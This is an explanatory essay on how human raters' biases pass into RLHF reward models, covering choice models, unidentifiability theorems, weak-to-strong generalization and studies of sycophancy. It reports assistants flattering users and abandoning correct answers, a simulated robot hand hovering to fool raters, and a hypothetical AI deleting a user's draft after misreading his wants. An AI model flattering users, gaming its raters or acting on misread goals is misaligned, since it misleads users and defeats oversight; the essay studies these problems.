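# Human biases as a limit on learning from human feedback, and whether AI assistants can reduce them

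## How human ratings become a reward, and how their errors get in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. Human raters, also called annotators or labellers, compare answers from the system, and a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Further training then pushes the system towards answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the method famous, and much of chatbots' tone and format comes from it. For commercial models, the raters are mostly paid workers whom developers find through outside firms.

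Human choices are no longer the only training signal. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so developers train on the outcome of the check. They also use comparisons made by other AI models, in proportions they mostly don't disclose. But they still use human ratings. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs paid workers do to improve the company's models. Ratings matter most on questions that no program can check, where raters' mistakes are also hardest to spot.

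### From a choice to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes the usual recipe, which goes back to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. They give it a prompt, draw two answers from it and show both to a rater, who picks one. Some early projects asked raters for more detail. Anthropic's raters used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no middle point for a tie, but training still used only which answer they preferred. Each comparison therefore gives a single bit of information, with no reason for the choice. The preferred answer may also be wrong, because a rater shown two wrong answers picks the less bad one.

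From many such records developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer that produces the number. Raters never supplied any numbers, though, so the developers need an assumption about how a hidden reward turns into a visible choice. The standard one is a logistic model of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

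The left side is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. On the right, r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. The logistic function, logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes one half, large positive numbers come close to 1, and large negative numbers come close to 0. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably a rater picks the answer with the higher reward. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the rater picks A about 52% of the time when β = 0.1, about 73% when β = 1, and more than 99% when β = 5.

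The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. β also cannot be estimated separately from the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same predictions. Developers usually set β to 1 for every rater and every question, and Lambert's version of the formula leaves it out. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that, when a rater picks the answer with the lower reward, this approach attributes the choice to noise of the same kind and strength for every rater and question.

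The reward model is trained to give the highest possible probability to the choices raters made. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. Over many comparisons of the same kind, the average penalty is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match how often raters made each choice. The reward model therefore learns the pattern of raters' choices, including the effects of whatever influenced them.

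In the last step the reward model stands in for the raters. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The policy writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No person needs to look at these answers. Because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, developers add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the ideal outcome of this trade-off. In a notation where λ stands for the optimisation pressure, or how hard training pushes towards high reward, it reads:

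new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(λ × reward)

At λ = 0, the policy does not change. As the penalty weakens, λ rises and the policy concentrates on whatever the reward model scores highest, including any feature that raters favoured by mistake. A small bias in the ratings can therefore grow during training.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A user might ask a chatbot to confirm his belief that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. Of two possible answers, one politely corrects him, and the other agrees and compliments him on knowing a well-known fact.

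Suppose first that every rater favours the correct answer, but that in 10% of comparisons someone misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. The correct answer then wins 90% of the time. With β = 1, inverting the logistic function gives a reward gap equal to the natural logarithm of the odds, which is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.20, in favour of the correct answer. These random errors shrink the gap but do not reverse it, and adding raters makes the majority verdict more reliable. A single rater is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote of three raters about 3% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 0.03% of the time.

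Now suppose that 60% of raters choose the flattering answer because they like its tone or share the user's belief. The inferred gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, in favor of the flattering answer. This is systematic error, or bias, so hiring more raters makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. With a hundred raters, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 0 to 0.8, so the result could still be a fluke. With ten thousand, it runs from about 0.37 to 0.45. Adding raters also makes majority voting less accurate. A panel of three such raters picks the wrong answer about 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so about 98% of the time.

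Changing β does not correct the error in the second case either. If a developer decides that raters are less reliable than she thought and sets β to 0.5, the inferred reward gap doubles to 0.81, still in favour of the flattering answer. For any positive β, an answer that wins more than half of its comparisons must have the higher reward. A single β can represent how noisy raters are, but not a consistent bias in their choices. The choices alone also don't show which majorities were mistaken.

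Real biases are usually less clear-cut than a 60% majority on one question. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a more modest case, in which an unusual condition such as prolonged stress affects only a share of the ratings. If it affects a fraction f of them and moves the chance of choosing A by δ, the overall rate moves by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a pair that should have split evenly splits 53 to 47, which produces a gap of about 0.12 in the reward model's scores. That is tiny for one pair, but the effect can matter even when raters see different pairs. If the affected raters favour a certain kind of phrasing wherever it appears, the reward model can learn to score the phrasing itself more highly. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and the values are illustrations. Nobody has yet shown that stress shifts preference ratings in this way.

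Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish a shared lean from correlation between raters. A shared lean survives averaging even when every rater works independently. Correlation between raters who share an employer, a schedule or exposure to upsetting material lowers the amount of information in the data. In their example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, and together provide only about as much information as 48 independent people. This correlation is again an assumption, since nobody has measured it among RLHF raters. Individual quirks do little harm if they point in different directions. For example, some raters' preference for long answers and others' dislike of them behave like random error, provided that the two are equally common and equally strong.

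### Cognitive and social bias

A cognitive bias is a regular error that comes from the way people process a problem, typically from a mental shortcut that works well enough most of the time. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an example in 1983. They described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a philosophy student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, but it can't be more likely than the first. If twenty out of a thousand women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most twenty are feminist bank tellers. The extra detail makes the second option fit Linda better, and people judge how well each option fits her instead of how probable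 it is.

Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem to show how such an error would pass from raters to the reward model. If a chatbot produces both answers and raters compare them, most raters will prefer the wrong one, and the reward model will learn to prefer it too. Their paper also gives a medical example of anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first piece of information. A doctor sees asthma on a patient's chart and then gives too little weight to signs of heart failure.

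A social bias is a tendency to favour or disfavour people because of the group they belong to, or views and ways of speaking that a rater associates with a group. Stereotyping is the plainest example, and Horter and colleagues left it out of their experiments on cognitive bias because it is social. Evidence that raters' labels reflect their backgrounds predates RLHF chatbots. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sap and colleagues, who found that raters' identities and beliefs influence which texts they mark as toxic. They also cite Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

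A more varied group of raters may dilute a social bias, because different groups have different biases. It should help much less with the Linda problem, where most people make the same mistake.

Whether "error" is the right word depends on what raters are asked to judge. The Linda problem has a correct answer, but the question of whether a joke is offensive may not, and some researchers argue that disagreement between raters is often information worth keeping. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids this dispute in *Cognitive Science*, its research agenda on human supervision, which assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory discover, even if no rater can see it at the time. Calling ratings systematically wrong requires an assumption like this, which is safer for questions of fact than for questions of taste.

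### Where the errors enter

Limited attention and time are the most obvious sources of error in ratings. Mental shortcuts trade accuracy for speed, and Horter and colleagues note that people rely on them more under time pressure. Rating is also repetitive, and Lambert lists as an open question how hours of it might shift a person's preferences.

A judge's lack of knowledge is harder to overcome than a lack of time, because more time does not always supply the knowledge. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. These judges have to rely on other signs, such as a confident tone.

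Raters can also misjudge the abilities of the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road well away from it. A rater who thinks the car is an expert driver will prefer the short road. If the car is a mediocre driver, training on that preference may send it off the cliff. A study in the paper with human participants found that beliefs about a system's abilities change people's preferences, and that simple priming can change those beliefs.

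The design of the rating interface can also affect ratings. Lambert calls it more an art than a science, since little research exists on how small changes to the interface affect behaviour. Users may think a model is less intelligent just because it replied too fast. The opening words of an answer can have a disproportionate effect on which answer a rater chooses. A rater who also wrote the prompt may favour the answer that agrees with it, so some developers have wondered whether a different person should do the rating. Psychologists have found similar effects in other kinds of choice, where the order of the options, the wording of a question or the presence of a decoy shifts what people pick.

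Finally, errors can enter before any rating takes place, when a developer decides whom to hire as raters and what to tell them. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) treats RLHF as a kind of survey and finds that current practice falls short of survey researchers' standards, for instance in defining the population the answers should represent. Developers also instruct raters on what counts as good behaviour, and filter out or merge their disagreements. Any bias in the instructions reaches every rater, and the agreement it produces will look like a sign of quality.

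Some of these problems have ordinary remedies, such as more time per comparison or a better sample of raters. The knowledge problem gets worse as models improve, and it has led to a research field called scalable oversight, which looks for methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. An AI might correct raters' labels by picking out those that look biased, or it might help raters before they rate by finding evidence and pointing out flaws. Two AIs might also argue for opposite answers in front of the rater, in the hope that each exposes the other's mistakes.

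## A perfect record of human choices would not show which were mistakes

In 2015, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, used a thought experiment to examine whether a developer could overcome bias in ratings by watching people for longer and in more situations. He imagined a developer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The table would include her choice between any two answers a chatbot could give. The developer has to work out from this table, even roughly, what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because real developers, who have neither the computing power nor the table, face a harder one, but he still considered it wide open.

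A developer could build a perfect imitation of the person from the table alone, but the imitation would repeat her mistakes. A copy of the doctor who sees asthma on the chart and overlooks heart failure would overlook it too. To build an AI that does better than the doctor, a developer needs to know which entries in the table are mistakes and what the doctor would have done without them. Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of the person leads only to mimicry, even though a more accurate model is usually better in machine learning. Any improvement has to come from a model of human error. He doubts that such a model would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. A developer also can't check the model of error against the table, because the table records what the person did, not what she was trying to do.

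Steinhardt and Evans give a simulated example in which Alice has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last day. One program models her as rational apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. Another program, which allows for a tendency to overvalue immediate comfort, never reaches high confidence in that conclusion.

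An AI that assumes the wrong bias can also misread what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month ahead, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he misjudged how long the work would take. An AI that assumed he was impatient might instead infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, and delete his draft so that he could write it again.

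A model can predict a person's choices well and still be wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply likes boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A model that has her goal right but is slightly wrong about how the tasks lead to it can easily be less accurate.

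### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the problem into a theorem. They describe a person by two things. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, which stands for how much she wants it. A planner p is whatever leads from her wants to her actions, including her skill, her biases and her carelessness. Together they produce her behaviour π:

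p(R) = π

Suppose an observer knows a person's behaviour, π, perfectly and wants to recover the person's reward function, R. The observer also doesn't know the person's planner, p, which turns a reward function into behaviour, so there is one equation, p(R) = π, with two unknowns. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The record of behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

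That planner is artificial, but a more natural construction causes the same trouble. For any planner p, define its negative by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational, meaning it always does what is worst by its own standards. A chess player who wants to win and finds the best moves plays exactly like one who wants to lose and reliably picks the worst moves for losing, so an observer could not tell them apart after any number of games.

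The choice model behind RLHF has the same symmetry. It depends only on β(r(A) − r(B)), so reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all its predictions unchanged. Developers exclude the reversed reading by making β positive, which assumes that raters tend to choose what they want. This assumption about people is sensible, but no number of ratings could establish it.

A subtler ambiguity also remains when β is positive. Suppose that a rater's choices follow the sum q + b, where q is the real quality of an answer and b is the extra appeal of any flattery in it. We can infer this sum from her choices, up to a constant, but her choices would be the same whether she wants accuracy and mistakenly falls for flattery, or wants both and makes no mistake.

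Armstrong and Mindermann also put a bound on the possible regret, which is the value a course of action loses compared with the best course for the true reward. Drawing on an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever an AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. This is a worst case, and it assumes that the AI has no grounds for preferring one explanation to another.

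Scientists usually do have such grounds, because they prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the facts equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward. Every pair that fits must be able to reproduce π, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

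- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else
- the previous pair with both signs reversed.

Each absurd pair needs only the program for π and a few extra lines. A sensible pair is longer because it must state what the person wants and, separately, where she falls short of it. Its mirror image, which has the opposite reward, is only a couple of minus signs longer. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs and barely separates the sensible pair from its mirror image.

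This part of the result is less secure than the theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is longer in ordinary languages. Their claim would be false if there were a short rule for identifying a person's mistakes from her behaviour.

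They conclude that an AI needs what they call normative assumptions, which link behaviour to what people want and cannot be learned from observing behaviour. Their example is a spelling bee contestant who gets a letter wrong, curses, calls himself an idiot and looks at his feet. Anyone watching concludes that he wanted to spell the word correctly. But without an assumption that shame and regret reveal a mistake, the cursing is only more behaviour to explain. Asking people what they want has the same problem, since their replies are already in the record. People often agree about which actions are irrational, so they seem to share many of these assumptions. The theorem does not rule out finding out what people want, but some of the knowledge has to come from outside the record.

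### How much a wrong model of people costs

No developer will have a perfect model of human error, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward loses accuracy as the model gets worse. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measured error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

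The discouraging theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any set of observations and any assumed model of the human, there is a possible true model that is as close to the assumed one as you like but makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half its maximum. The proof deliberately builds a worst case by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, for example by making a very narrow band of actions around an observed one a billion times more likely. Real people are unlikely to differ from the assumed model in this way.

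The encouraging theorem excludes such spikes by requiring both models to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when the reward for chocolate goes up. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the models

where c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence halves the bound. In simulations with short-sighted or overconfident agents, reward errors stayed small when model errors were small. Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they reached the pad. As the researchers moved their assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards these players, their estimate of where the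 players were trying to land steadily improved.

For ratings, this result is limited by Hong and colleagues' assumption that a single reward best fits the data once the human model is right, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The bound is also tight only when the model is nearly right. Suppose a developer's model implies that raters will choose a flattering wrong answer 10% of the time. The divergence is about 0.002 if they actually choose it 12% of the time, but about 0.75, some 350 times larger, if they choose it 60% of the time. Hong and colleagues add that even a small error in the reward can lead to bad behaviour, because some environments amplify small disagreements.

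A developer might try to learn the biases from data instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents that searched small grids for rewards. Some agents were rational, some were short-sighted, some were too confident or too cautious, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network had to learn both how an agent planned and what rewards it sought. The researchers then had an optimal planner pursue the inferred reward and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward it earned.

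| What the program had to go on | Share of the best possible reward, averaged over 12 kinds of agent |
|---|---|
| True rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| Agents start out as near-optimal, then the network adjusts | 86% |
| Agents are rational apart from random noise | 80% |
| Agents are perfectly rational | 67% |
| No starting assumption about rationality | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network's imprecise planning reduced performance by more than learning the biases improved it. With a rational agent, an exact planner earned 98% and the network earned about 87%. The last row illustrates the theorem. With no starting assumption, the network predicted a rational agent's moves on new grids better than any other version, at 72% against 64% for the runner-up, but learned almost nothing about the agent's goals. These were simulations on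 toy problems, and each agent kept the same bias across all its tasks, whereas people's biases may vary between tasks.

### What people can do and what they can recognise as better

A model trained to imitate people is limited to what people can do. RLHF can go beyond that limit because raters judge answers instead of writing them. Someone who couldn't write a good sonnet can often tell which of two is better. Training can keep producing sonnets that she would rank above all the earlier ones, so the model may end up writing better than any of its raters.

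Learning from ratings has a higher limit, set by what raters can recognise as better. In a 2017 experiment, human raters trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it were grasping. The raters knew what grasping was, but they couldn't tell the difference from their viewpoint. Collecting more ratings helps correct for random errors, but systematic errors still steer training toward the wrong behaviour.

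Suppose an honest answer has quality q = 2 and no extra appeal, while a flattering one has q = 1 and extra appeal b = 1.5. The learned rewards are 2 and 2.5, so training favours the flattering answer even though its quality is lower. If both answers start out equally likely, the formula for the ideal policy gives the flattering one a probability of 62% at λ = 1 and more than 99% at λ = 10. If the honest answer had q = 3, the same training would favour it.

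A bias therefore does little harm while the real differences between answers are large and easy to see, and training on ratings can then improve a model greatly. The bias becomes a problem when the remaining differences in quality are smaller than the differences in appeal, or too subtle for raters to notice. This argument doesn't establish how soon a given model reaches that point, which depends on the task and on the size of the bias.

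### Noisy labels and weak teachers

Christiano concedes that the problem is already solvable in narrow domains. For example, people drive from one place to another more or less rationally, so a simple model of their errors is good enough. He doubts that this approach would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where the consequences spread far beyond one simple task.

A more general objection is that neural networks can learn well even from data with mostly wrong labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained to recognise handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled images added for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were right, hardly better than chance, yet the best network reached 91% accuracy. If networks can learn from such data, a few biased raters seem a minor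 worry.

The wrong labels in this experiment were spread evenly across the digits, however, so they largely cancelled out. With 20 bad labels for each good one, the right digit still gets about 14% of the labels and each wrong digit 9.5%, a small but consistent lead. Rolnick and colleagues also tried concentrating the errors on particular wrong digits, at the same ratio of bad labels to good. The network's performance held up until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one, and then it fell. The errors also depended only on which digit an image showed, not on anything else in the image. Neither condition holds when 60% of human raters prefer a flattering falsehood, because the wrong answer is then the most common label and the raters' errors depend on a feature of the answer itself.

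Stronger evidence against a ceiling comes from models that outperform their teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They scored the result by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

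(student − weak teacher) / (same student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

A score of 0 means the student only matched its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between these two levels, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. This can work because a capable model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and even flawed labels can be enough to bring it out. The results were particularly poor for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF.

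Later work has clarified when a student improves on its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, because the student can combine what it learns from the teacher with knowledge the teacher lacks. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations: the student may have greater capacity than its teacher, have stronger limits on its complexity during training, or stop training before it has learned all the teacher's errors. According to one earlier theory, reviewed in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the gain depends on the student being unable to fit the teacher's mistakes.

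*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this precise for students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels. Such a student reproduces the teachers' errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds. The student's error is 6 in the world where it can represent the teachers' largest errors and 3 in the world where it can't.

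Human bias seems to be a kind of error that a strong model can represent. "Agree with the user" is a simple rule, and models are trained on vast amounts of writing in which people flatter one another. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives sycophancy as its main example of an error that training encourages a model to learn, because one simple rule accounts for many of the ratings. Burns and colleagues raised the same doubt about their own experiment. Their student models may not have already learned how a small model errs, whereas future models will have learned a great deal about how people err.

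Using many teachers helps if their mistakes differ. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a strong model learned how much weight to give each of several weak teachers. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, without being told which one that was. But Li and Cai show that disagreements cannot reveal an error that all the teachers share. If the true answer were higher by some amount and every teacher's error were lower by the same amount, the labels would be identical. Labels from many raters can therefore leave the same ambiguity between what people want and the mistakes they make. Consistent with this, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that when both the original training data and the weak labels contain bias, mixing them does not generally lead to the right answer, however much data there is.

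Weak-to-strong results are evidence against the claim that a model can never be more accurate than the people who rate it. They give much less reason to expect a model to avoid errors that nearly everyone makes and that it can easily learn to predict.

### Known biases and checkable answers

A bias that the developer understands may even help reveal what a person prefers. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges the same way whatever speed she prefers, so her driving shows almost nothing about her preferences. A short-sighted driver who cares enough about speed swerves off the road to overtake. In a test with four possible sets of preferences, watching the short-sighted driver gave about half of the information needed to identify which set she had, while watching the far-sighted driver gave almost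 none.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as merely noisy, the rewards they inferred could be less accurate than their initial guess. They often did much better when they knew the type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength.

For ratings, this suggests measuring how much flattery sways people and subtracting the effect. A developer can measure it on questions whose answers she already knows, much as Shah and colleagues gave their program some tasks with known rewards. Li and Cai prove that a limited number of correct labels can supply information that disagreement between teachers does not. But the correction must also work on questions whose answers nobody knows, and it will fail there if flattery sways raters more on hard questions than on easy ones.

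Tasks that a proof checker or a set of tests can score avoid the problem, because the reward doesn't depend on a person judging the answer. Training on them can take a model past anything its developers could do or even recognise, so superhuman mathematics or chess is not evidence against the ceiling argument. People still choose the theorem and write the tests, and they can make mistakes in doing so. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Tests can show that the code produces the expected outputs in the cases they cover, but someone still has to judge whether it does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run and whether the model answers questions about it honestly.

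## Raters who prefer to be agreed with

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes, or seems to believe, even when that belief is false. Researchers can now trace this bias from individual ratings, through the reward model, to a chatbot that had 500 million weekly users.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first detailed evidence. The Anthropic team first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user doubted its answer and asked if it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27% (for Llama 2). Assistants that could correctly name John Donne as the author of a poem discussed it as Sylvia Plath's if the user thought she had written it.

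All five assistants had learned partly from human feedback, but that doesn't show that raters caused the behaviour. A model can also pick up deference from ordinary text, or from the example conversations it learns from before RLHF. So the team examined the ratings.

### What predicts a rater's choice

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the data Anthropic had collected to make its assistants more helpful. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or a better match for the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a logistic formula like the one behind a reward model, except that the reward was a weighted sum of these features. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it, nearly as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data, which predicted about 72%.

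Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. Raters also favoured truthful answers. The preference for agreement was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

This analysis did not separate agreement with users who were right, which isn't a mistake, from agreement with users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), working at Meta, made that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. They applied this method to three collections of ratings. HH-RLHF, which includes the data that Sharma and colleagues used, comes from paid workers. Chatbot Arena comes from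 users of a public website who vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment comes from raters in five countries.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

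Much of this lean toward agreement was appropriate. When the user made a valid factual claim, the difference was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the difference fell to 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and was slightly negative in Community Alignment, but it rose to 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. A general liking for flattery explains these results poorly. Still, a reward model could learn to score agreement highly from the valid claims and then do the same for invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out this risk but did not train models on the ratings to test it.

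### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

Sharma and colleagues also directly tested the choice between correction and agreement. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception they prepared a bare correction, a correction that explained why the user was wrong, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic answer as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

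The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored sycophantic answers above corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

The team also asked people to choose between the sycophantic answer and the explained correction. Five paid workers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

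These workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. Some of their errors probably came from being unable to tell a good argument from a bad one, a different bias with the same effect on the reward. The sycophantic answers were also much more polished than a typical flattering reply, so the experiment is closer to a test of how well a very capable sycophantic model could mislead raters than an estimate of everyday error rates.

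### How training enlarges a small lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns a lean of a few points in the ratings into a large one. They start from the formula for the ideal policy, which weights each answer's old probability by e^(λr), where r is the reward.

Take a single prompt that contains a false belief. Let a = 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and a = 0 for one that does not. Then

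change in the rate of agreement = Cov(a, e^(λr)) / E[e^(λr)]

The covariance and the average, E, are both over the answers that the model gave before this training. Training increases sycophancy if the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher e^(λr) on average than the others. The formula holds because the new rate of agreement is the average of a × e^(λr) divided by the average of e^(λr), and subtracting the old rate gives the covariance divided by the average of e^(λr).

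Since an answer either agrees or doesn't, we can also write the result in terms of odds. Let m₁ be the average of e^(λr) among agreeing answers and m₀ the average among the rest:

new odds of agreement = old odds × m₁/m₀

Suppose that all agreeing answers get one reward and all corrections another, and that 60% of raters choose the flattering answer. The reward gap is then ln 1.5, as in the Great Wall example, so m₁/m₀ = 1.5^λ. A model that agrees 30% of the time starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. At λ = 5 the odds are 7.6 times as high, about 3.25, so the model agrees 76% of the time.

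| λ | Agrees 30% at first, gap from a 60% majority | Agrees 30% at first, gap from a 56% majority | Agrees 0.1% at first, gap from a 60% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 35% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 76% | 59% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 96% | 83% | 5.5% |

The middle column uses a majority about as small as the largest effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' analysis. If nothing else in the reward offset it, strong enough training would still make the model agree most of the time. (The values of λ are only illustrations, because what counts as strong depends on the scale of the rewards.)

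The last column shows why a model that is confident in its own knowledge barely moves. When λ is small, the formula simplifies to

change in the rate of agreement ≈ λ × p(1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting)

where p is the initial rate of agreement. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 for a model that agrees 30% of the time and about 0.001 for one that agrees 0.1% of the time. Training can only shift probability towards answers that the model already gives, and a confident model hardly ever gives the sycophantic one. Shapira and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the amplification. That is true for moderate pressure, but at λ = 20 even the confident model in the table would agree 77% of the time. Only a model that never gives the sycophantic answer is completely safe.

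The simplified formula also contains the mean-gap condition. Under weak pressure, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections, and shrinks if they have a lower one. Under strong pressure, the averages can be a poor guide, because e^(λr) gives enormous weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct an example of this, and the reverse case is more worrying. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth earns 3, for an average of 0.3. At λ = 0.5, training lowers the rate of agreement from 30% to 26%, so a developer who tested the model this early in training would conclude that it was becoming more honest. At λ = 2, training raises the rate to 71%.

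Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a matching formula:

change in the rate of agreement = N × Cov(a, u^(N−1))

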